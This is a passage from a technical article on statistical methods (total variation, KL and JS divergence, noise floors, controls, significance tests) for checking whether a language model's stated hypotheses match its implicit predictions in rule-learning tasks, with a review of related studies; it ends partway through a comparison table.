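*Total variation distance*, the measure behind that range, is also half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ · (0.204 + 0.104 + 0.100) = 0.204

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any group of numbers. Here the difference is largest for the powers of two, which have probability 0.804 under one distribution and 0.60 under the other.

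*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average cost, in bits, of using one distribution to predict outcomes that actually follow another. If the outcomes follow a and the predictions come from b, it is

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(y) · log₂(a(y)/b(y))

The KL divergence from stated to implicit is 0.22 bits, but from implicit to stated it is infinite, because the list excludes odd numbers and the model assigns them a probability of 0.10. Someone who used the list to predict the model's answers would eventually see a number they had called impossible. *From Prompts to Posteriors* measures KL from the correct posterior to the model's because that direction heavily penalises a model for discarding a hypothesis too early. For the same reason, measuring from implicit to stated exposes omissions from a list.

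*Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, m = (a + b)/2:

JS = ½ · KL(a‖m) + ½ · KL(b‖m)

In the example, m is (0.702, 0.248, 0.050), the two KL terms are 0.091 and 0.047, and JS is 0.069 bits. JS is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it always lies between 0 and 1 bit. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) uses it alongside total variation to compare distributions of a model's replies. Some papers report JS in natural-log units (0.048 here) or take its square root (0.26), so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same form.

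A second invented model shows how the measures differ. It has the same list, but its implicit probabilities are 0.60, 0.40 and 0, so it assigns zero probability to odd numbers.

| Measure | Running example | Second model | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.204 | 0.204 | The amount of probability that differs, wherever it is |
| JS divergence | 0.069 bits | 0.037 bits | Outcomes that one side considers nearly impossible |
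| KL, stated to implicit | 0.22 bits | 0.14 bits | Outcomes that the list expects and the model doesn't |
| KL, implicit to stated | Infinite | 0.16 bits | Outcomes that the model expects and the list excludes |

Total variation is the easiest measure to explain and a good main figure to report. JS is worth reporting too, because a high JS for a given total variation suggests that the stated hypotheses and the predictions differ on which outcomes are possible.

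Membership probabilities don't sum to 1 across numbers, so each number needs its own comparison. The absolute differences between the implicit and renormalised stated values are 0.03 for 32, 0.23 for 10 and 0.04 for 87, with an average of 0.10. Squaring the differences gives large gaps more weight, so the number 10 accounts for 95 percent of the total squared difference, compared with 76 percent of the total absolute difference. Absolute differences are better for reporting the typical gap, unless one large miss matters more than several small ones, in which case squared differences are better.

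### Clipping

The usual way to get a finite KL divergence is to clip, which means replacing every 0 with a small number and rescaling. *From Prompts to Posteriors* clips at 10⁻⁶. In the example, the result depends mostly on the number chosen:

| Stated probability for odd numbers, before rescaling | KL, implicit to stated | JS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 bits | 0.049 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.60 bits | 0.065 bits |
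| 0.000001 | 1.59 bits | 0.069 bits |

Each further tenfold reduction in the clipping value adds about 0.33 bits to KL, without limit, while JS converges. A KL figure from clipped data therefore can't be interpreted without the clipping value, and figures from studies that clip differently aren't comparable. A value with some justification is better than an arbitrary one. For example, the default treatment of the vague entry assigned 0.05 to odd numbers, which would reduce the divergence from infinity to only 0.06 bits, though this whole change comes from an assumption about one vague phrase.

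Measurements of a model's predictions can contain a similar artefact. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, measured the probabilities that models gave to three possible next symbols. Some of the software returned only the most probable tokens, and a small fixed value replaced the probability of any missing symbol. As a result, two models with different architectures got exactly the same score. Ozelim and Zenil traced the fault by noticing that two of the three symbols had identical probabilities, which is very unlikely in a real measurement. Requesting more tokens fixed it.

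### Where the disagreement lies

An average over all items can hide where a disagreement comes from. For example, Ozelim and Zenil enumerated 86 million short programs for a tiny computer, calculated exactly what a Bayesian learner with a stated prior would predict, and compared language models with that learner. In one task, the model saw the start of a program's output and predicted whether the next symbol would be 0, 1 or the end of the output. The "end" symbol accounted for 89 percent of the average divergence, and at some positions the Bayesian reference was a poor guide to when outputs ended, because the researchers had selected outputs by length. Ranking the models by average divergence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the "end" symbol alone (a rank correlation of 0.97), but a very different order from ranking them by their predictions of 0 and 1 (0.18).

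Signed differences for each type of item are more informative. In the example, subtracting the stated from the implicit next-number probabilities gives −0.204 for powers of two, +0.104 for other even numbers and +0.100 for odd numbers. These differences always sum to zero, so they need to be reported separately. The model gives powers of two less probability than its list implies, and about half of the difference goes to odd numbers, which no clear rule on the list allows.

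*Entropy*, Σ p(y) · log₂(1/p(y)), measures how spread out a distribution is. In the example, it is 0.71 bits for the stated probabilities and 1.30 bits for the implicit ones, so the model is less certain in its predictions than in its list. Ozelim and Zenil compared models with a Bayesian reference and found that the models' entropy was also higher, at 1.46 bits after one example, compared with 0.93 for the reference.

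Two distributions with different entropies may have the same ranking of outcomes and differ only in sharpness. Fitting a temperature T tests this by raising each stated probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A T above 1 flattens the distribution and a T below 1 sharpens it, but no positive T changes the order of the outcomes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the same property to compare models before and after compression, since a change of temperature alters only the total variation and leaves every top choice in place.

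The odds of a power of two against another even number are about 4.1 to 1 in the list and 2 to 1 in the implicit predictions. Applying a temperature of 2.04 to the stated probabilities makes the odds equal, with 0.667 for powers of two, 0.333 for other even numbers and 0 for odd numbers. Total variation falls from 0.204 to 0.100. The remaining 0.100 is the probability of odd numbers in the implicit predictions. No temperature can remove it, because the stated probability of odd numbers is 0, and 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. So about half of the disagreement comes from the sharpness of the stated probabilities, and the rest comes from the list excluding odd numbers.

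The fitted temperature depends on how the numbers are grouped. If each class's probability is spread evenly over its members, the odds between one power of two and one other even number are 30 to 1 in the list and 15 to 1 in the predictions. A temperature of only 1.27 reconciles them. Temperatures are therefore comparable only between analyses that group the numbers the same way.

### The noise floor

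A distance can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero. Two batches of 100 replies drawn from the same distribution of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would have a total variation distance of about 0.07 on average.

Variation in the replies is only part of the noise floor, because models also react to changes of wording that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1 percent of the answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9 percent rate is not evidence of sensitivity to gender. When Yang and colleagues added this kind of baseline to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect. The same method still clearly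 detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

A model can give different answers to identical prompts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' output, reports that one such model gave inconsistent answers on more than a fifth of repeated prompts. The software that runs a model can also affect its answers. Ozelim and Zenil ran the same two models through a commercial service and on local machines, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0. Where both versions answered, only 28 percent of the answers were identical for one model and 34 percent for the other. All answers used in a consistency check should therefore come from the same service, preferably within a few days.

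To estimate the floor in the number game, the experimenter can measure three distances in the same way and with the same number of replies:

- between the projections of two lists from separate chats;
- between two sets of implicit predictions, from prompts with different wording;
- between a list's projection and a set of implicit predictions.

If the average distances were 0.08, 0.07 and 0.20, the disagreement would be well above the floor, but not if the lists differed from each other by 0.18. The floor is probably still a little too low. Yang and colleagues used rewordings that each changed about as many tokens as the edit they were testing, but no rewording of "Does the program accept 10?" changes a prompt as much as asking for a list of rules does.

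It also helps to measure an upper reference point, such as the distance to a randomised baseline. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that models and people gave to political speeches. With detailed categories, the total variation distance was 0.49 between models and people, 0.45 between two groups of people, and 0.75 between people and a randomised baseline, so the models were nearly as close to people as people were to each other. With broader categories, the three distances were 0.32, 0.19 and 0.59, and the models were clearly further from people than people were from each other. The detailed categories had obscured this gap by raising the human floor, which is another reason to group the hundred numbers into a few classes.

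### Controls

A distance above the noise floor still has several possible explanations, and each control below is meant to rule one out.

**Applying a known rule.** The model may hold the rules it stated but make mistakes when applying them. To check for this, the experimenter can give the model a rule and ask about the same items. Liu and colleagues did this with the true rules, and some models made many errors. When the examples leave the true rule uncertain, the experimenter can supply each rule the model listed. Suppose the model accepts 10 with a probability of 0.98 when we tell it the rule is "even numbers", and 0.02 when we tell it the rule is "powers of two". Weighting these by the stated confidences gives (0.20 · 0.98 + 0.70 · 0.02)/0.90, or 0.23. Mistakes of this size would raise the stated value for 10 by only 0.01, so they couldn't account for a reading of 0.45.

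Swapping lists between example sets tests whether a model's list of hypotheses matches its predictions only because of something that holds for every example set, such as a general preference for even numbers. The experimenter compares the list for 16, 8, 2 and 64 with the predictions for 16, 23, 19 and 20, and with those for a closer set such as 16, 8, 2 and 60. If swapped lists fit as well as the right ones, a small distance between list and predictions is no evidence that the list describes what the model inferred from these examples.

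**Swapping lists between models.** Any capable model might list "powers of two" here and predict to match, so one model's list could describe another model's predictions equally well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this with 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Like Hu and Levy, they compared models' answers to questions about grammar and word choice with probabilities read directly from the models. On grammar, a model's answers agreed only weakly with its own probabilities (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

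A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities. A fair control in the number game therefore needs a closely related model. If a model's stated hypotheses match its own predictions better than those of a very different model, that may only mean that the two models have different expectations. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that the conclusion that models don't introspect in such judgments rests on null results, so the tests could have missed a small advantage.

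**Comparing the list with a fitted Bayesian model.** If a model's list is a good account of its predictions, it should predict them better than a general-purpose model of the number game does. The experimenter could start with the Bayesian model that Bazigaran and Sohn used, adjust its prior to fit the language model's answers on some example sets, and then test whether it or the lists better predict the answers on other sets. If the fitted model predicts better, the lists are probably missing something systematic, and the adjusted prior may show what. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) does something similar for people. It trains a neural network to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then trains it further on people's answers. The retrained network predicted those answers better than the original model, and it gave much more influence to "evens",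 "odds" and rules about a number's last digit.

### Significance tests

The hundred readings for 16, 8, 2 and 64 aren't independent, because one missing rule can distort many of them. To draw a conclusion about a model in general, the experimenter needs many example sets and should treat each set as one observation.

A *bootstrap* estimates how much the result depends on which sets were chosen. With 40 sets, a program draws 40 at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and subtracts the average noise floor from the average distance. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form an approximate confidence interval, and if the whole interval is above zero, the disagreement probably isn't an accident of the sample. Each draw should keep a set's distance and its noise floor together, as Yang and colleagues do with their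 paired conditions. Closely related sets should also stay together. Ozelim and Zenil had a second version of every task with 0s and 1s exchanged, and always resampled the two as a pair.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino resample individual replies. This shows how precisely they measured one distribution, but not whether another example set would give a similar result.

A *permutation test* suits the swapped lists. The program shuffles the lists among the example sets thousands of times and counts how often a shuffled pairing fits as well as the real one. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses 20,000 such shuffles to test whether models chose differently alone and in a group. In the number game, passing this test shows only that the lists carry some information about the predictions. The lists could still be far from consistent with them.

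*McNemar's test* is for paired yes-or-no results. Liu and colleagues use it to compare models' direct answers with the answers that follow from their stated rules. Suppose the true rule is known for each of 100 example sets, and the experimenter asks one question per set. The counts might be:

| | Stated rule gives the right answer | Stated rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer is right** | 60 | 24 |
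| **Direct answer is wrong** | 8 | 8 |

Of 100 cases, the direct answers are right in 84 and the stated rules in 68. Only the direct answers are right in 24 cases, and only the rules are right in 8. McNemar's test uses just these 32 cases. If the two methods were equally accurate, the 32 cases should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would then have a probability of 0.007, so the direct answers are probably more accurate.

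McNemar's test detects a difference in accuracy, so it can miss disagreement. If the two methods disagreed in 32 cases out of 100 and the split was 16 to 16, the test would find no difference. It also requires turning every probability into a yes or no. In the running example, the implicit 0.45 and the stated 0.22 for 10 both become "no", and the two sides also agree about 32 and 87, so the test would miss the disagreement entirely. Yang and colleagues make the same objection to counting changed answers, and they found that per-item measures such as JS detect effects much more reliably.

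With enough data, nearly any difference becomes statistically significant. *JudgeSense* explains that if two prompts produce even slightly different distributions, the hypothesis of exactly zero difference is false before anyone collects data. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance how far above the noise floor a distance must be to matter, for example 0.05.

### Two requirements from research on human learning

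Psychologists have faced a similar problem in studies of human learning. In many experiments, people learn to perform a task but can't state the rule behind it, and some researchers concluded that they had learned the rule unconsciously. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argued that this conclusion requires a test of what people can report that meets two criteria. The *information criterion* requires the test to ask about the information that drives their performance. The *sensitivity criterion* requires the test to detect all the relevant knowledge, or at least as much as the performance test does.

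Shanks and St. John illustrate both with a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues. A target appeared in one of four quadrants of a screen, and people pressed a button to show which. Its position on every seventh trial depended on its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. People got faster with practice and slowed down when the rule changed, yet nobody could state the rule or even say which four trials mattered. Shanks and St. John reply that people didn't need the full rule to get faster. Given only the position on trial 6, some positions on trial 7 were twice as likely as others, but the experimenters would not have counted a report of that pattern as correct. People also had to give their reports without the screen, the buttons or the rhythm of the task to help them remember. Shanks and St. John accept that performance and verbal reports can differ, but they consider this only very weak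 evidence that the learning was unconscious, and no evidence that conscious and unconscious learning work separately.

The criteria concern the tests, so they apply to language models without any assumption about consciousness. Asking a model for rules fails the information criterion if it is using something else. For example, in the study *Implicit In-Context Learning*, OpenAI's o3-mini read 24 sentences of an artificial language and then judged whether 96 others were grammatical. It rejected nearly all of them, including the correct ones. When asked how it had decided, it often replied that it couldn't find a general rule and had rejected any sentence that didn't exactly match one it had seen. This report described its behaviour well, but someone who scored only its knowledge of the grammar would conclude that it couldn't report what it had learned. In the number game, the 0.10 for odd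 numbers might come from their closeness to the examples. The prompt can allow for this by asking for "any rule or pattern, including similarity to the examples".

The sensitivity criterion is harder to meet. Listing at most five rules resembles free recall, where people must produce everything from memory, while a token probability can reflect even a slight preference for 9. Shanks and St. John cite evidence that recognition tests, which show people the candidate answers, detect memories that free recall misses. The equivalent for a model is to have it rate a supplied list of rules that includes candidates such as "any number from 1 to 100". If the projection of these ratings matches the model's predictions and the projection of its own list doesn't, this suggests that the original list was an insensitive test. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a supplied list can also put new ideas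 into the prompt.

Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as alike as possible in everything but the instructions. For a language model, that means using the same description of the program, the same examples and the same reasoning setting. In a study they discuss, asking people about their awareness during learning raised the share of relationships they seemed aware of from 18 to 77 percent. A language model has an advantage over people here, because running the tests in separate chats keeps one from affecting the other.

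### From pattern to reading

The following table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern. Several patterns can occur together, as with sharpness and odd numbers in the running example.

| Pattern | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The whole range of distances is below the noise floor, and swapped lists fit worse | The list and the predictions agree, to the precision of the test |
| The distance is small, but swapped lists fit just as well | The items or example sets are too alike to test agreement |
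| The noise floor lies inside the range left by unmatched mass | No conclusion until the vague entries are clearer |
| The distance is above the floor, and a fitted temperature removes most of it | The same ranking with different sharpness |
| The gap remains at any temperature and falls on items that no listed rule allows | A missing hypothesis, or predictions based on similarity |
| The model makes similar errors when given the rule | Trouble applying rules, whatever the model inferred |
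| A supplied list matches the predictions and the model's own list doesn't | The request for a list was not sensitive enough |
| The list predicts a closely related model's answers equally well | The list reflects what such models generally expect, with no sign of special access to this model's predictions |
| A fitted Bayesian model predicts new answers better than the list does | The list omits something systematic |
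| The gap is above the floor and none of the controls accounts for it | A real disagreement between stated hypotheses and implicit predictions |

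## What experiments on rule learning have found

In the experiments below, models give a single rule, yes-or-no answers, or both. None of the experiments runs the full check, which requires a ranked list of hypotheses, a confidence for each, and a probability for every held-out item. Most also score the answers against the true rule, which tests whether the answers are correct, not whether a model's stated rule agrees with its predictions. If the true rule is "powers of two", a model that states "even numbers" and accepts 10 is wrong both times, but its prediction is consistent with its stated rule.

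Scores for correctness can still put a lower limit on disagreement when every question has only two possible answers. The model's direct answer and the answer that follows from its stated rule then differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Let b be the share of questions on which only the direct answer is right, and c the share on which only the rule's answer is right:

disagreement = b + c

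difference in accuracy = b − c

The share of questions on which a model's direct answers and stated rules disagree is at least as large as the difference in their accuracy. If the direct answers are right 80 percent of the time and the stated rules 55 percent, the two differ on at least 25 percent of the questions. If their accuracies are equal, they could still differ on many questions, because each could be right where the other is wrong.

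### Direct answers against stated rules

Liu and colleagues came closest to the full check. In their task, an item has seven or eight features (x1, x2 and so on), each of which is low, medium or high. A hidden rule determines whether an action helps or hurts the item. The rule sets a condition, such as "x1 is low or medium", on each of three or four features, and the other four are irrelevant. Of the 48 rules, 16 require all the conditions to hold, 16 require at least one, and 16 require more than half (two out of three, or three out of four).

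Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B each received 100 or 200 examples, half labelled "helps" and half "hurts". In one prompt, the model labelled a new item with a single word. In another, it wrote out the rule, and a program applied that rule to new items.

If several rules had fit the examples, a model could have reasoned correctly and still stated a wrong one. Liu and colleagues therefore enumerated the possible rules of each type and eliminated those that contradicted an example. For the "three out of four" rules, a median of 41,537 wrong rules still fit the examples after five had been given, 660 after twelve and 4 after thirty. Only the true rule was left after 100 examples in 47 of the 48 cases, and after 200 in all 48.

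The wrong rules disappear quickly because each has to agree with the true rule on every example. If a wrong rule differs from the true one on at least a share δ of items (averaged over the two labels), it survives H examples with a probability of at most (1 − δ)ᴴ. The chance that any of N wrong rules survives is therefore at most

N · (1 − δ)ᴴ

With 40,000 wrong rules and a δ of 0.1, this bound is about 0.00003 for 200 examples. For 100 examples it is slightly more than 1, which guarantees nothing, so the exact count was worth doing.

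A perfect learner would thus score 100 percent on both tasks. An imperfect learner should find prediction easier, because several rules that fit the examples can give a particular item the same label. In the median case, 7 to 21 examples were enough to determine a test item's label, but determining the whole rule took 14 to 52. A model that used only some of the examples could therefore predict fairly well and still state the wrong rule.

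That is the pattern the experiment found. In the table, the ranges cover the four models, and guessing would score 0.50.

| Conditions that must hold | Accuracy of direct answers | Accuracy of stated rules | Features listed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72–0.83 | 0.52–0.63 | 7.2–7.5 |
| At least one | 0.69–0.80 | 0.50–0.51 | 6.9–7.5 |
| More than half | 0.67–0.73 | 0.51–0.53 | 6.6–7.5 |

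Qwen's direct answers and its stated rules gave different labels for 102 of the same items. Only the direct answer was right on 84 of these, and only the stated rule on 18. The two methods differed on 109 items for Llama, 120 for Gemma and 112 for Mistral. If the models were about as accurate here as in the main test, these totals are roughly 30 to 40 percent of the items. The stated rules also gave the wrong label for 32 to 39 percent of the items that the models had labelled correctly. If the two methods were equally accurate, the probability of such lopsided counts would be below 0.0001 for every model (McNemar's test).

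### What was wrong with the rules

No model ever listed exactly the right features. The models tended to list nearly all the features (see the last column of the table), and a simple calculation shows why this is so damaging. Suppose a stated rule is correct except that it adds conditions on the four irrelevant features, each allowing two of the three levels.

If all conditions must hold, an item that satisfies the true rule has a (2/3)⁴, or 0.20, probability of also satisfying the four extra conditions. The stated rule wrongly rejects the other 80 percent of such items and scores 0.60 on a balanced test. If one condition is enough, an item that should be rejected has only a (1/3)⁴, or 0.01, probability of failing all four extra conditions. The stated rule then accepts almost everything and scores 0.51. Both scores are close to the measured ones, so the extra features alone could account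 for most of the failure.

For rules that needed only one condition, the models gave the right levels for just 5 to 24 percent of the relevant features they listed. Their usual mistake was to allow one level too many. For the "more than half" rules, they almost never stated the right number of conditions, and three of the four models always set it too high when they got it wrong.

Counting exact matches makes the models look slightly worse than they were. When all conditions must hold, the line "x3: low, medium, high" excludes nothing, so adding it to a correct rule doesn't change which items the rule accepts, but an exact match on features would count it as an error. Qwen's rules of this type never matched the true features exactly, yet 6 percent of them gave the same result as the true rule on every input tested. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem, because they depend only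 on which items a rule accepts.

The wording of the request may also have contributed. It presented the task as an update to a current rule, "NONE", and included an instruction to change that rule as little as possible. The question about a new item had no such instruction. The format also had no way to express uncertainty, so a model unsure which features mattered could only include or omit each one. Some of the long lists may therefore reflect uncertainty that a ranked list would have shown.

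The gap also appears beyond these artificial items. On MONK-1, a standard test with a known rule, the direct answers scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the stated rules 0.48 to 0.52. On a data set about mushrooms, the direct answers scored 0.73 to 0.96 and the stated rules 0.46 to 0.67. Gemma and Mistral listed an average of 12 or more features for the mushrooms, although the reference list has four. Listing too many features is only a tendency, since Llama listed an average of just 1.8 of MONK-1's features, when three are relevant.

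### Hints and extra reasoning

Liu and colleagues then gave the models parts of the answer. Telling them how many conditions the rule had, or which levels were allowed, left the share of correct rules at 9 percent or less. Naming the relevant features raised the share to between 19 and 84 percent for rules whose conditions all had to hold, but it stayed at zero for the other two types of rule.

Giving the features and levels together had a much larger effect. The models then stated 97 to 100 percent of the "all" rules correctly and 81 to 100 percent of the "at least one" rules. But for these two types, the features and their levels are the complete rule, so the result mostly shows that the models could copy a rule from the prompt. For the "more than half" rules, accuracy ranged from 0 percent for Gemma to 100 percent for Mistral. It was at least 81 percent for every model when the prompt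 also gave the required number of conditions.

When the researchers added one wrong level to each feature in the hint, the share of correct rules fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule type. In the twelfth, the share was already zero. For the "at least one" rules, it fell to between 0 and 38 percent. The labelled examples were enough to show that the added levels were wrong, so the models seem to have relied more on the hint than on the examples. Asking a model to rate a supplied list of hypotheses carries the same risk.

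The models didn't reliably state better rules when asked to reason briefly first, or to criticise and correct their first attempt. The resulting rules scored between 0.47 and 0.59. Qwen's score on the "all" rules fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with reasoning and to 0.56 with self-correction.

These models were not specially trained in long reasoning, and models that were may behave differently. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested 11 models on Wason's rule-discovery game, in which a player works out a hidden rule about number triples by proposing triples and learning whether each one fits. Models found the rule much more often in a thinking mode, which generates a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The improvement did not come from a greater willingness to test triples that conflicted with their current guess. The study measured how often models found the rule, so it does not show whether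 thinking also brings a model's stated rule closer to its own predictions.

### Training a model to do both

The clearest separation between stating a rule and predicting from it comes from a training experiment by Liu and colleagues. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 3,000 rules of the "more than half" type. One version learned only to state the rule behind a set of examples, while another also learned to label new items. The test used 570 new rules whose combinations of relevant features did not occur in training.

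| Training | Accuracy of direct answers | Rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Stating rules only | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Stating rules and labelling items | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Both trained versions also did well on types of rule that were not in their training data. The version with both kinds of training stated 94 percent of the "all" rules and 98 percent of the "at least one" rules correctly, and its direct answers scored 0.97 and 0.99, respectively.

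The model trained on rules alone (middle row) could state nearly every rule, but its answers about new items were no better than guesses. The untrained model had some ability to predict but could not state the rule. Neither skill guarantees the other. However, training on rules alone may have damaged the model's ability to give one-word answers, which would also explain the middle row. Checking the probabilities of "helps" and "hurts", along with the probability that falls outside the answer format, would help distinguish these explanations.

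If 97 percent of the rules stated by the version trained on both tasks are right, and 98 percent of its direct answers are right, the two must agree at least 95 percent of the time. This agreement doesn't mean that the model uses its stated rules to make predictions, because the training supplied correct answers to each task separately. The method also needs examples whose true rule is known, which is rare outside the laboratory.

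### Older models

The four large models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or January 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Earlier work suggests that the ability to state a rule can improve sharply from one generation of models to the next. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested models up to GPT-4, and they had done most of the work by June 2023. Their data set, ArticulateRules, contains strings of five words or numbers, each labelled "True" or "False". A typical rule is that the string contains the word "lizard".

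For each model, the researchers chose the three kinds of rule that it applied most accurately and asked it to state the rule. Curie, a model with 13 billion parameters, succeeded 1 percent of the time, while GPT-3 succeeded 7 percent of the time and GPT-4 72 percent. When the models only had to choose between two descriptions, GPT-4 was always right and the others did no better than chance.

The scoring tested whether a model's stated rule agreed with its own labels. A rule counted as correct if it described those labels on a wide range of inputs, even if it wasn't the rule the researchers had in mind. To find out how a model was actually labeling inputs, the researchers also tested it on altered strings, for example with "frog" split into "fro g" or "cat" replaced by the Spanish "gato". Only GPT-4 averaged above 90 percent on the altered strings, with GPT-3 just below. The smaller models'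 labels followed the intended rules less closely, so their failure to state those rules is harder to interpret.

After fine-tuning on ten kinds of rule, GPT-3 labelled more than 90 percent of strings correctly for each kind, including altered strings, but it stated none of 200 rules correctly. Training it on correct explanations left the share of rules it stated correctly at zero for seven of the ten kinds and raised it above 15 percent for only one. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, later learned to state 97 percent of its rules correctly, so GPT-3's failure wasn't a general limit on language models. The comparison is rough, though, because Qwen filled in a fixed format and GPT-3 had to write free text.

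### Right answers from unintended rules

Reasoning models from 2025 show a different pattern on visual puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, then a new grid to change in the same way. In a single reply, the model had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words.

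With the grids written out as numbers, o3 solved 77 percent of the puzzles at its medium reasoning setting, Gemini 66 percent and Claude 60 percent. People, who saw the grids as images, solved 73 percent. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colour numbers that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted every demonstration and gave the right output, although the number standing for each colour was arbitrary. The equivalent in the number game would be to explain 16, 8, 2 and 64 with "powers of two except 32", an error that would show only in a prediction about 32.

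Beger and colleagues found that even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. The human rules came only from puzzles that people had solved, which makes the comparison less direct. The demonstrations also allowed more than one rule, and Claude's rule produced Claude's answer, so an unintended rule isn't an error in the model's account of itself.

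The researchers report that the finished grid followed the model's own rule in more than 90 percent of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. This is much closer agreement than Liu and colleagues found. But the model gave the rule and the grid in the same reply, so it could have made them match. Each puzzle also has only one test grid, so many different rules could have passed.

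When the models saw the puzzles as images, the gap reversed, and their stated rules were better than their answers. At the same medium setting, o3 solved only 6 percent of the puzzles, or 29 percent when it could also run Python code, but a substantial share of the models' rules still captured the intended idea. This was partly because the models misjudged the size of the grids. A correct rule and a wrong grid don't match exactly, so the figure of over 90 percent must rest on a fairly lenient standard or on a sample with few such cases.

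### Inferring a model's hypotheses from its predictions

The main number-game studies infer which hypotheses would best explain a model's yes-or-no answers. They never ask the model to list its rules, so they can't measure whether such a list agrees with its answers, but the inferred hypotheses suggest what an accurate list should contain.

Bazigaran and Sohn compared several versions of the Bayesian model of the number game with answers from o1-mini and from people. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergences, where lower values mean a better fit.

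| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, half of the prior on mathematical rules | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, adjusted to fit | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No preference for smaller rules | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The adjusted model gave mathematical rules 90 percent of the prior for people and 100 percent for o1-mini, so for o1-mini it put no weight on intervals such as "16 to 23". An average over many hypotheses fitted people's answers much better than any single hypothesis did. For o1-mini, the best fit came from using only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood and ignoring the prior.

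That version explains why o1-mini, given a single example such as 10, rarely accepted any other number. The hypothesis with the highest likelihood after one example is the smallest set that contains it. Because the Bayesian model's intervals include single numbers, the smallest set containing 10 is 10 alone. With four examples, o1-mini was about as far from the full Bayesian model as people were.

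Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that o1-mini may not consider several hypotheses at once. But Wagner and Abend's argument about one-word answers offers another explanation. After one example, almost no other number has more than a 50% chance of fitting the rule, so a model that always gives its best guess will say "no" to nearly all of them, however many hypotheses it is considering. Asking o1-mini for a ranked list of hypotheses after a single example would help distinguish these explanations, because one hypothesis should dominate the list only if the first explanation is right.

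Padmanabhan and colleagues used a simpler method. For each set of examples, they checked which of 33 number properties, such as "even" or "power of two", best matched the numbers a model accepted. Without hints, the models only weakly preferred the smallest property that fit, and they also tended to say "yes". Llama 3 8B said "yes" to 85 percent of the questions, and people to 24 percent. A second game, about 500 well-known cities, gave a similar result. Given Frankfurt and Marseille as examples, a learner that follows the size principle should prefer "European cities" to "cities in the northern hemisphere".

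A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, at least for GPT-4o. It scored 0.98 out of 1 when asked whether a number had a given property, and 0.78 when asked whether all the numbers in a set shared a property. The hints that made its predictions resemble people's described both the examples and the number it was asked about, so GPT-4o could have answered by comparing the descriptions, without forming a hypothesis of its own.

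GPT-4o's predictions changed in a similar way when the prompt instead contained two worked examples, each giving an answer and then a rule that justified it, and the model had to come up with the property itself. Since the answer came before the rule in these examples, prompting the model to think in terms of rules may have been enough to change its predictions, even before it wrote one down. This is another reason to ask for the rule and the predictions in separate chats.

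Newer models can still differ from people in the number game. In one example from *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine judgments, only 2 of 11 people thought that 41 was likely to come next after 15, 39 and 35. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 all answered "yes" in each of ten runs, always giving the reason that 41 is odd, like the earlier numbers.

The paper concludes that the models commit to the first compact rule that fits, whereas people also consider how close a number is to the examples. This case was chosen to illustrate the problem and is one of those where the models differed most from people, so it can't show how common the pattern is. The ten identical answers don't prove complete confidence in "odd numbers" either, since the models may always output their best guess. Their stated reason matches their answer, but both appear in the same reply, as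 with the grid puzzles.

### Comparing the designs

The studies hold different things constant, which limits what each can establish about agreement.

| Study | What stays the same | What the study compares | Does it test agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
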